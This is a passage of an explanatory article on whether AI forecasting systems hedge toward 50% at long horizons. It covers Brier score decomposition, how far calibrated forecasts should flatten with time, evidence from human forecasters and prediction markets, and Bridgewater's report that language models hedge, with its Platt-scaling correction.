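# Do AI forecasters hedge toward uninformative probabilities on distant questions?

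## Forecast probabilities and how they are scored

An AI forecaster is a language model, sometimes combined with search and other software, that assigns probabilities to future events. Researchers ask these systems hundreds of questions at a time and score each answer once the outcome is known, which can take anywhere from days to years.

ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, asks both kinds of question. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, lists two from the test's round of 28 September 2025: whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later, and whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The horizon, or the time between a forecast and the date the question settles, is thirty days for the swimming record and more than four years for Mars. For the record,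 a forecaster can look up the coming races and how often such records fall, and should end up close to certain. Mars depends on rocket programmes, budgets and politics that nobody can predict in detail, so some retreat from certainty looks reasonable. The retreat may be small, though, because a landing needs years of visible preparation, and a forecaster who sees little of it may be nearly as sure about Mars as about the swimming record.

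The first question is whether AI forecasters' probabilities move toward an uninformative middle as the horizon lengthens. The second is whether any such movement reflects a real lack of information or a habit learned in training. To answer either clearly, we first need to say what makes a probability good. Forecasters have several measures for that, which are easy to confuse.

### How a language model produces a probability

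A language model's forecast is a number in the text it writes. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems under the name FutureEval, has published the procedure behind its own bots. Software searches the news and pastes a summary into a prompt of about thirty lines, along with background, the exact criteria for a Yes and today's date. The prompt contains instructions to write down how much time is left, the outcome if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. The model's last line has the form "Probability: ZZ%". The software does this five times and submits an aggregate of the answers.

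*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that combines several forecasts of the same event and then applies a statistical correction for the biases of language models. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, cites a Metaculus estimate that this kind of software built around a model helps about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves.

A system's final probability depends on its prompt and on how its answers are processed, as well as on the model. The Metaculus prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which on most questions pushes the answer toward No, not toward 50%. Averaging several answers moderates the most extreme ones, and a statistical correction can make the result more extreme again. If a system's probabilities flatten at long horizons, the cause may be the model's training or any of these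 additions, and finding out which requires holding the additions fixed. Metaculus does this when it compares models, as with its 65 in-house bots of spring 2026, which shared a single prompt.

### The Brier score

The usual way to grade such percentages is the Brier score, which comes from a paper on weather forecasting, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It codes each event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, squares the difference between that number and the stated probability, and averages the squares over all questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, whatever happens.

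The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is then

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster's report, *p*, cannot change *q*(1 − *q*). The other term, (*p* − *q*)², is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they actually believe. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the standard name for a score with this property, a strictly proper scoring rule. Many sensible-looking scores lack it. For example, if the score were the plain distance between probability and outcome, a forecaster who believed in an 80% chance would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% but only 0.20 for saying 100%, and so would benefit from exaggerating. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected penalty rises if the forecaster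 exaggerates or hedges, where hedging means stating a probability closer to 50% than their information warrants.

### One set of questions, five forecasters

Suppose a forecaster faces a large set of questions, half about events with a true chance of 80% and half about events with a true chance of 20%, and can tell which is which. Honestly reporting 80% and 20% scores 0.16 on average. Hedging to 60% and 40% scores 0.20, and so does overconfidently reporting 100% and 0%, because both miss the true chance by 20 points and the penalty is the same in either direction. Always reporting 50% scores 0.25.

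The Brier score alone cannot tell timidity from boldness, then, and it also hides a difference between the timid forecaster and the one who always says 50%. To see it, one has to take the score apart. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how in 1973. Put all the questions that received the same probability into one group. Group *k* has *n*ₖ questions, a stated probability *p*ₖ and an observed frequency *o*ₖ, which is the share of its events that happened. Write *b* for the base rate, the share of events that happened across all *N* questions. Then

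Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty
= (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

Reliability measures the gap between the forecaster's stated probabilities and what happened. Despite its name, lower values are better, and zero means perfect calibration, where 80% of the events given an 80% probability happen. Resolution measures how far the outcome frequencies in the groups differ from the base rate, which shows how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. It is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals the score of someone who always gives the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* counts a forecast as useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, because only then does it score better than always giving the base rate.

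The base rate in the imagined set is 50%, so uncertainty is 0.25 for every forecaster. The table adds a fifth forecaster, who reports honestly on a random half of the questions and says 50% on the rest.

| Stated probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Variance of the stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (honest) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
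| 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Honest on half, 50% on the rest | 0 | 0.045 | 0.205 | 0.045 |

The 60/40 forecaster has the same resolution as the honest one because it still separates every likely event from every unlikely one. Only its probabilities are wrong, so the whole loss of 0.04 is a loss of calibration. The constant 50% is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events happen, but it has no resolution. "Drifts toward the middle" and "loses resolution" therefore describe different failures, although people often use the phrases interchangeably.

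The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistician can always correct reliability after the fact but cannot improve resolution this way. Anyone who knows the 60/40 forecaster's habit can read 60% as 80% and 40% as 20%, and recover a score of 0.16. Moving probabilities away from 50% like this is called extremizing. No such correction helps a forecaster who always says 50%. The fifth forecaster's score of 0.205 is almost the same as the 60/40 forecaster's 0.20, and both give probabilities closer to 50%, but the fifth has lost half its resolution and relabelling cannot restore it.

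On real data these quantities are estimates, and they are imprecise when groups are small. Among ten events with a true chance of 80%, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so seven or nine out of ten would be unremarkable. Distinguishing a forecaster that hedges from one that reports its actual uncertainty therefore requires many resolved questions at the horizon of interest, and distant horizons have the fewest.

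### Sharpness

The last column of the table measures sharpness, which is how close the stated probabilities are to 0 and 1, regardless of the outcomes. Sharpness is the easiest of these properties to observe, because it can be measured before the events are decided, but it is also the easiest to misread. For example, the 100/0 forecaster is the sharpest of the five but does no better than the timid one.

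Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that a forecaster should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. They used a simulation to show why calibration is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a random number to represent the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number, with a variance of 1. An ideal forecaster saw the state and stated exactly that curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes, a wider bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 2. Both forecasters passed a standard check of calibration, but the ideal forecaster's curve was narrower, and so sharper.

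The same reasoning explains the table. Three of the five forecasters are calibrated, and the honest one is the sharpest of the three and has the best Brier score. Gneiting and colleagues deliberately left their principle as a loose conjecture, but *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives a precise version: among forecasts whose stated probabilities match what then happens, the sharpest is also the one with the best score. The variance of the reports equals the resolution in the three calibrated rows but not in the other two, where sharpness does not show how much the forecaster knows.

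If an AI forecaster's probabilities cluster closer to 50% for events five years away than for events next month, its distant forecasts are less sharp. The forecaster could have less information about distant events and be reporting its uncertainty honestly, or it could be well informed but habitually hedge. We can't tell which without knowing the outcomes.

### Two ways to be uninformative

A forecast is uninformative if it does not distinguish its question from others. In the 80/20 example, only 50% is uninformative, because it is also the base rate. Real question sets are lopsided. Metaculus reports that 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 tournament resolved No, as did about 70% on its main site. On the tournament's questions, a constant forecast of 33% scores about 0.22 and a constant 50% scores 0.25. Neither has any resolution, so the extra 0.03 comes entirely from miscalibration.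 The gap widens as events get rarer. If one event in twenty happens, forecasting the base rate scores 0.0475, while a constant 50% still scores 0.25.

A forecaster who runs out of specific information stays calibrated by falling back on the base rate, like the climatological forecaster in the simulation, but usually not by falling back on 50%. The two kinds of drift can also move a forecast in opposite directions. A system that has Mars at 10% would go up if it drifted toward 50%, and probably down if it drifted toward the rate at which ambitious spaceflight deadlines are met. A low probability doesn't prove insight either, since a model could answer 5% to every question of the form "will this happen by that year?" and look decisive while giving its user no information about any of them.

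How impressive a score looks also depends on the baseline. Bastani and colleagues measured progress from 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, to a perfect score of 0. On that scale, their best human forecasters had covered 68% of the distance in October 2025, with a score of 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had covered 60%, with a score of 0.101. Both shares would be smaller if measured from a base-rate forecast, which is usually harder to beat.

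### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

Since then the best systems have closed most or all of that gap. In FutureEval, Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten Pros, forecasters chosen for their records on the platform. In spring 2026 the two teams answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the Pros gave to it. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. A score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability, in relative terms, than the Pros did.

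The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer average of −0.26, statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still took six of the top ten places in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

These scores also give rough evidence about hedging. On the 80/20 questions, the 60/40 forecaster would lose about 9 points per question to an honest opponent under this rule, and the constant 50% forecaster would lose about 19. According to Metaculus, the bots' deficit to the Pros on yes-or-no questions alone was 14.8 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 2.51 in spring 2026. The first deficit could come from heavy shading toward the middle or from ignorance, and the score can't distinguish the two. The second leaves little room for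 heavy shading relative to the Pros, unless the bots made up the loss with better information. The spring results are suggestive of mild hedging, because the Pros did better on 64% of all questions but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A hedger loses a little whenever the expected outcome happens and gains a lot when it does not. Other explanations would also fit, such as slightly overconfident Pros.

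ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments), supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked highest and was the first named system to beat the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

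Good Judgment, which sells the services of superforecasters and so has a stake in the matter, goes further in *Not So Fast*. It objects that a climate database can settle some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that some systems may simply repeat the market price. Bastani and colleagues had already found GPT-4.5 doing this, with forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Copying makes hedging harder to study, because a system that copies a price takes on the market's calibration and reveals nothing about its own. However, although *AIA Forecaster* did worse than the prices on a set of heavily traded markets, a blend of its forecasts with the prices beat the prices alone, so its forecasts contained information that the prices lacked. The FutureEval result is also harder to dismiss, because those bots competed with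 humans on the same questions in the same season. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concluded in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short-horizon questions. The spring FutureEval questions opened between 7 January and 15 April and settled by the end of May, so all ran for less than five months. According to Metaculus's schedule, the summer round stopped opening questions a few weeks before 1 September. A system joins the main ForecastBench leaderboard 50 days after it submits, so its first ranking on questions drawn from data series such as share prices is based on those that settled within about seven weeks. Preliminary rankings appear after about ten days. McIntosh's record fit this kind of timetable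 easily, but the Mars question stays open until somebody lands or the deadline passes.

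## How far a good forecast should flatten with time

Forecasters usually know less about distant events than about near ones, so their probabilities for distant events should vary less from question to question. The size of this effect depends on the kind of event, and for some common questions the probability should instead move closer to 0 or 1 as the event gets further away. Before calling an AI forecaster's drift toward uninformative probabilities excessive, we need to know how much an honest, well-calibrated forecaster would drift.

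### Why less information means less spread

Take a large set of yes-or-no events of which a share *b* will happen, and a calibrated forecaster who gives each event a probability *P*. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, splits the variance of the outcomes into two parts:

*b*(1 − *b*) = Var(*P*) + E[*P*(1 − *P*)].

The left side depends only on the events. Var(*P*) is the variance of the forecasts, which equals resolution for a calibrated forecaster, and E[*P*(1 − *P*)] is the forecaster's expected Brier score. Their sum is constant, so when the variance of the forecasts falls, the expected Brier score rises by the same amount.

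Suppose the forecaster answers the same questions a year earlier. Each earlier probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold a year later. Someone who is equally likely to be at 90% or 30% next year should say 60% today. If they said 80%, they would expect to lower their forecast on average, so they should lower it now. Averages vary less than the numbers that go into them, so the earlier forecasts lie closer together. A forecaster with no specific information gives every event the probability *b*, so the spread is zero.

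Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, worked out the general version for any quantity scored by squared error. As the horizon lengthens, the variance of the best forecasts never rises and their error never falls. The average forecast equals the average outcome at every horizon. When they tested the Federal Reserve's forecasts of growth and inflation, they found departures from this standard that conventional tests often missed.

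Forecasts should flatten toward the base rate because their average should match the share of events that happen. If 30% of the events in a set happen, the average probability should be 30% whether the forecasts are made a week or a decade ahead. A forecaster whose average moves toward 50% as the questions get more distant is making a mistake.

### A situation that may change

Suppose that two evenly matched companies compete for the lead in a market, and that the lead has a 5% chance of changing hands each month. The correlation between today's leader and the leader in *h* months is then 0.9ʰ, because each month multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.05. The chance that today's leader is in front after *h* months is

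½ + ½ × 0.9ʰ.

| Months ahead | Chance that today's leader is in front | Best attainable Brier score | Variance of the honest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |
| 6 | 77% | 0.1794 | 0.0706 |
| 12 | 64% | 0.2301 | 0.0199 |
| 24 | 54% | 0.2484 | 0.0016 |

The last two columns add up to 0.25 in every row, as the law of total variance requires. The forecast's distance from 50% shrinks by a tenth each month, but its advantage over always saying 50% shrinks by almost a fifth, because the score squares the distance. At twelve months, an honest forecaster still gives 64% but scores only 0.02 better than someone who says 50%.

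If the situation changes this fast, failing to flatten a forecast at long range does more damage than flattening it completely. One month ahead, a forecaster who retreats to 50% gives up an advantage of 0.2025. Twelve months ahead, the same retreat loses only 0.02, while staying at 95% loses about 0.095.

In *How far can we forecast*, Breitung and Knüppel (2017) call forecasts useless once their error variance is at least as large as the variance of the target, and they develop tests for the horizon at which that happens. The market example never quite reaches that point, but its forecasts soon become impossible to distinguish from useless ones in practice, because separating a true probability of 54% from 50% by two standard errors takes more than 600 independent questions.

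The example converges on 50% only because the companies are evenly matched. Suppose instead that an economy spends 10% of its months in recession, and that the correlation with its present state is again multiplied by 0.9 each month. If it is in recession today, the chance of recession is 91% a month from now, 58% after six months, 35% after twelve and 17% after twenty-four. The forecast should pass through 50% in about the eighth month and keep falling toward 10%. If the economy is not in recession today, the chance rises from 1% after one month to 9% after twenty-four, and never exceeds 10%. A forecaster who had drifted to 50% by then would score 0.25, when 0.09 was attainable.

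### Events with a deadline

Many long-range questions ask whether something will happen by a certain year, such as whether a human will land on Mars. If the event has a 10% chance each year, independent of the years before, the chance that it happens within *T* years is 1 − 0.9ᵀ. That is 10% after one year, 65% after ten and 96% after thirty. The correct forecast passes 50% in the seventh year, then becomes sharper again as it approaches 100%. The best attainable Brier score rises from 0.09 at one year to 0.25 near the crossing, then falls to 0.04 at thirty years.

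This is consistent with Patton and Timmermann's result, which concerns forecasts of a fixed target made at different distances. "Within ten years" and "within thirty years" are different events. On the thirty-year question alone, the usual rule holds, and the possible forecasts spread out as the deadline approaches. The forecast starts at 96%, jumps to 100% if the event happens, and otherwise falls to 65% with ten years left and 10% with one year left. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, gives a physical example of a prediction that gets easier with distance. A double pendulum moves chaotically a second after its release, but an hour later it will predictably be hanging straight down.

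Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report real forecasts of a deadline event in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1997 they asked 34 forecasters for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The eleven specialists in nuclear proliferation gave average probabilities of 5% within ten years, 11% within twenty-five, 29% within fifty and 40% within a hundred. This steady movement toward the middle is close to the 12%, 23% and 40% that a constant risk of 5% per decade would produce for the three longer periods. The non-specialists gave averages of 13% within ten years and 42% within a hundred. For a single forecaster who started at 13%, a constant risk would lead to 75% within a hundred years. Disagreement within the group could explain much of the shortfall, because a forecaster who gave 0% for ten years would,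 under a constant risk, also give 0% for a hundred. Nearly identical mid-range averages can thus come from quite different reasoning, and neither group's average shows whether anyone hedged.

The compounding formula also assumes the yearly chance is known. Suppose the forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The probability for the first year is still 10%, but for ten years it is 52% instead of 65%, and for thirty years 73% instead of 96%. If the true rate is 2%, the event will probably not have happened even after thirty years. A forecaster who is unsure about the rate should therefore stay nearer the middle at long range than the formula implies. An AI forecaster that gives 73% for a date thirty years away could be hedging, or it could be allowing for this uncertainty.

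### What people do over months

The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, collected the most detailed evidence on short horizons. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed the project's 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, which stayed open for 114 days on average. Forecasters gave the outcome they thought most likely an average probability of 65.4%, and those outcomes occurred 63.3% of the time.

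On a given question, people's confidence and accuracy rose together as the closing date approached, with confidence staying slightly ahead. People therefore flattened their earlier forecasts by roughly the right amount, or if anything slightly too little. The clearest exception was forecasts above 95%, which were generally no more accurate than those between 86% and 95% and did especially badly when people made them early in a question's life.

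The sponsors had also chosen questions that looked hard, avoiding events with a chance below 10% or above 90%. Early forecasts on such questions would be fairly near the middle even if nobody hedged. If many of the questions had instead asked whether well-established borders would move, the same people would have given those questions early forecasts near zero.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts*, found a different pattern in prediction markets, where the price of a contract that pays out if an event happens serves as the event's probability. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to expiry, but for more distant events they were too low when the event was likely and too high when it was unlikely. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of market calibration in different subject areas, describes the same finding as underconfidence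 that is worse the further a contract is from expiry.

Market prices on distant questions are closer to 50% than lack of information warrants, and this bias grows with the horizon. A trader who pays 90 cents for a contract that is nearly certain to pay a dollar in five years earns about 2% a year, so the contract can stay underpriced even when everyone knows the likely outcome. Researchers who judge long-range AI forecasts against market prices risk mistaking this bias for good judgment.

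On Manifold, a play-money market site, early forecasts also drift toward the wrong probability. According to *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated*, probabilities cluster around 50% early in a market's life and near 0% and 100% as it approaches resolution. Some of this movement is expected, because calibrated forecasts should change as news arrives. But only about 36% of Manifold's questions resolve Yes, and the early probabilities are too high. Traders with little information should have started nearer 36%.

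### What people do over decades

Evidence on longer horizons is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found many such forecasts hard to learn from, partly because vague wording makes a forecast difficult or impossible to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected explicit probabilities since the 1980s, but most covered only one to five years. Over that range, both specialists and generalists were less accurate about more distant events, and how quickly their accuracy fell varied with the region, period and subject.

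The 2024 paper follows a smaller set of forecasts over a much longer period. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked 47 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within five, ten and twenty-five years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders, including successful secessions. They chose these subjects because change is slow and rare, which gives long-range forecasters a fair chance. The table gives the specialists' results. The base-rate score is what a forecaster would get if they knew in advance how often such events would happen, but not where.

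| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Brier score for the base rate | Specialists' Brier score | Average probability, events that happened | Average probability, events that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 58% | 3% |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 62% | 4% |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 72% | 9% |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 28% | 3% |
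| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 37% | 6% |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 37% | 14% |

At every horizon, the specialists' average forecasts on both subjects stayed within about four percentage points of the share of events that happened, and did not drift toward 50%. The specialists were better at telling cases apart on nuclear status than on borders. On nuclear status, the gap between the last two columns grew from 55 points at five years to 63 at twenty-five. On borders, the gap was 23 points at twenty-five years, and the specialists scored only slightly better than the base rate.

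A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, makes the comparison with a measure that ignores calibration. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5. Specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on nuclear status at twenty-five years, while border forecasts at five years scored 0.86. The subject mattered more than the extra twenty years, which is a good reason to doubt any single rule for how much forecasts should flatten per year.

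The evidence is thin, though. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' success rests largely on identifying those three. The answer scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so people had to choose between 0% and 10% for rare events. Zeros made up 65% of all answers, and some of that sharpness came from rounding.

Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people raised their probabilities enough as the deadline moved out. A 20% chance over five years compounds to 36% over ten and 67% over twenty-five. Most of those who started at 10% or more ended up below the compounded value. The researchers suggest that these people anchored on their first answer and adjusted too little. They also considered whether the risk changes over time, but rejected this for border changes between 1997 and 2022.

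The outcomes partly support the people who adjusted less. Borders changed in 10% of cases within five years, which would compound to 41% over twenty-five years, but the actual figure was 23%. A mixture of risky and safe borders would produce this pattern, because the riskiest ones tend to change early and leave the safer ones behind. A forecaster who cannot fully tell the two kinds apart is like the one who was unsure between 2% and 18%, and should also give a lower long-range probability than the simple formula does. Low long-range forecasts therefore don't prove on their own that human forecasters anchor, though they may well do so.

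How far ahead such forecasts remain useful depends heavily on the baseline. Tetlock and colleagues extended a fitted curve beyond the data and projected that border forecasts would stop beating a constant 50% forecast just after fifty years, while the nuclear specialists would still beat it at a hundred years. But the border forecasts had lost most of their advantage over the base rate by twenty-five years.

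### Why distant questions can look easier

Researchers can study the effect of distance by comparing short-range questions with long-range ones, or by following each question as its date approaches. The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose forecasts of a close election have an average Brier score of 0.24 a month ahead and 0.16 on the last day, while forecasts about a quiet border score 0.02 five years ahead and 0.01 one year ahead. Forecasts on each question improve as its date approaches, but across all four scores, the forecasts made a year or more ahead are much more accurate than those made within a month. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

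An analysis by niplav covered about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record their predictions. Across all forecasts, the correlation between time to resolution and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus, meaning slightly worse scores at long range, and −0.02 on PredictionBook, meaning slightly better ones. Across whole questions, the correlation was −0.05 on PredictionBook, and there was no detectable relationship on Metaculus. Within questions, earlier forecasts were on average less accurate on both sites, as the theory predicts.

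The signs of these estimates are more trustworthy than their sizes. niplav's straight-line fits within questions imply Brier scores above 1 for forecasts made more than a year ahead, which is impossible. Estimates of how far ahead forecasts become random range from under a day to more than 10²⁰ years, depending on the curve and the grouping. In a later review, niplav warned that the study had contained large mistakes and might still contain some.

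Charles Dillon analysed much of the same data for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. On PredictionBook, the average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. The distant forecasts were also sharper, with a smaller share at 50%. Dillon attributed this to the kinds of questions people ask about the distant future. An AI forecaster given these questions could likewise look more decisive on the distant ones while still hedging on every question.

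Events also happened less often than the PredictionBook users expected, and the gap was wider for more distant events. To correct forecasts more than five years ahead, Rethink Priorities fitted a line that turns a stated 20% into about 6% and a stated 80% into about 58%. This means the low forecasts were too close to 50% and the high ones too far from it. Overestimating the chance of Yes produces both errors, so an overall measure of overconfidence can hide this bias. Dillon suggested that people neglect base rates and hesitate to give very low probabilities to plausible-sounding events years away, but advised against relying on the exact correction.

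On Metaculus, the same analysis found fewer extreme probabilities at long range and apparent underconfidence at every range. Part of that underconfidence may come from averaging each question's forecasts over time. If forecasters correctly put an event at 50% until news halfway through the question's life settles that it will happen, their average forecast is 75%. Every question with that average resolves Yes, so perfectly calibrated forecasters appear underconfident.

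The PredictionBook analyses have a different weakness, because they measure distance to the date when someone judged the question, not to its original deadline. For the event with a 10% yearly chance and a ten-year deadline, an honest forecaster starts at 65%. If the event happens early, the question closes early and counts as a short-range forecast. A question stays open for at least nine years only if the event hasn't happened by then, and only 10% of those questions resolve Yes. The forecaster was right to say 65%, but those forecasts look far too high in the long-range group, which may explain some of the excess optimism on PredictionBook. Sorting deadline questions by the time left until the deadline, regardless of when they close, removes the distortion.

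## The pull toward 50% in AI forecasts, and its correction

According to *AIA Forecaster*, a November 2025 technical report by researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater, language models hedge their forecasts, often giving about 60% to an event whose true probability is 85% and stopping at 95% when the outcome is certain. The researchers suspect the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that steers a model toward answers people rate highly. Rewording the prompt did little to reduce the hedging, so they moved the models' forecasts away from 50% afterwards.

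This diagnosis also applies to short-term questions. Both of the report's worked examples concern events thirty days ahead, and its test questions settled within about a year. If Bridgewater is right, AI forecasts are already too close to 50% on short-term questions, and any further shift toward 50% at longer horizons would add to that error.

The step from 85% to 60% is an illustration, since nobody can observe the true probability of a single event. Bridgewater supports its diagnosis with two samples of a model's written reasoning and with the improvement in the Brier score when it moves forecasts away from 50%.

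### Two samples of a model's reasoning

Both samples come from o3, a reasoning model made by OpenAI, working from information up to 21 July 2024. The first question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would show a positive total return by 20 August, which it did. The model started from 62%, given that the index had risen in roughly 61% of past months. It then lowered its forecast to 60% because the Federal Reserve might signal that interest rates would stay high and because trading is thin in summer.

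This forecast shows little sign of hedging. It is one point below the historical rate, though the model described it as just above. An index that rises in 61% of months will usually rise, so the outcome doesn't show that 60% was too cautious. It was too cautious only if the evidence available in July justified a much higher number. The model also gave reasons specific to the question for its two-point cut, whether or not they were good ones. If 62% was right, the cut made the expected Brier score 0.0004 worse. Bridgewater's correction would have turned the 60% into 67%. If the historical rate was right, the expected score would then be 0.0036 worse than for a forecast of 61%.

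The second question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle. The record had stood for fourteen years, so the model estimated a 0.13% chance, approximately, that it would fall in any given week. At that rate, the record would have about a 99.4% chance of surviving an ordinary month. But this month included the Paris Olympics, and swimmers tend to break records at major meets. There was also a small risk of a misleading update to Wikipedia, which would be used to resolve the question. The model wrote that it had lowered its probability from 98% to 97% to hedge these "low-but-non-zero unknowns".

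This looks more like the habit Bridgewater describes, because the model's output describes the adjustment as a hedge. But the last percentage point may only reflect uncertainty about the Olympics and Wikipedia, which any careful forecaster would allow for. If 98% was right, removing that point worsened the expected Brier score by 0.0001. Neither sample shows anything close to a fall from 85% to 60%, so most of the evidence of hedging comes from the scores.

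### Platt scaling and the recalibration slope

Bridgewater's correction is called Platt scaling. It works on log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. Log odds are 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%. Platt scaling multiplies them by one number and adds another:

ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *a* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *c*,

where *p* is the stated probability and *p*′ the corrected one. When *c* is zero, this is the same as

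*p*′ = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

A multiplier *a* above 1 extremizes every forecast, meaning it moves the forecast away from 50%, and a multiplier below 1 moves it toward 50%. Bridgewater uses *a* = √3, or about 1.73, with no shift. The table also shows results for 2.27, the multiplier that would have worked best on the report's main test.

| Stated probability | Multiplied by √3 | Multiplied by 2.27 |
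|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% | 72% |
| 70% | 81% | 87% |
| 85% | 95% | 98% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Probabilities below 50% move by the same amounts in the other direction, so √3 turns 40% into 33%.

With enough resolved questions, researchers can fit *a* and *c* to the outcomes. The fitted *a* is the recalibration slope. A slope above 1 means the forecasts were too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme. The forecaster who says 60% and 40% when 80% and 20% are right has a slope of 3.4.

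The shift, *c*, corrects a different bias, expecting Yes too often or too rarely. A multiplier alone cannot correct this bias, because it treats Yes and No symmetrically. Rethink Priorities' correction for distant forecasts on PredictionBook, for example, amounts to a multiplier of only 1.1 with a shift of −1.2.

### How much the correction helped

Bridgewater tested the correction on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024. For each question, ten copies of the model searched the news independently and each gave a probability. The average of the ten scored 0.1140. Multiplying its log odds by √3 lowered the score to 0.1076, an improvement of nearly 6%. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%.

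The researchers took the multiplier, √3, from a 2022 paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on combining experts' opinions. Fixing it in advance guarded against tailoring it to the test questions. When they instead fitted the correction to those questions, leaving out each one in turn, the score was 0.1071, hardly any better.

They also fitted the correction on an older set of questions from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi and colleagues, 2024). That paper describes an early system that added news search and structured prompts to GPT-4-class models and came close to the accuracy of human crowds without exceeding it. With the correction fitted on those questions, Bridgewater's forecasts scored 0.1104. The improvement was only a little over half as large, so the best correction for one set of questions was not the best for the other.

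The best multiplier for the AI system on the July 2024 questions was 2.27, well above 1, as expected if the system hedges. But it is smaller than the 4.3 needed to turn 60% back to 85%, as in Bridgewater's illustration. A multiplier of 2.27 raises 60% only to 72%.

Bridgewater also applied the correction to the combined forecasts of the superforecasters who had answered the same questions. The best multiplier was 1.72, almost the same as the one Bridgewater uses for its models. RLHF can't explain why the correction helped the superforecasters, so either they hedge too or extremizing helps for some other reason.

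### Why averages are too timid

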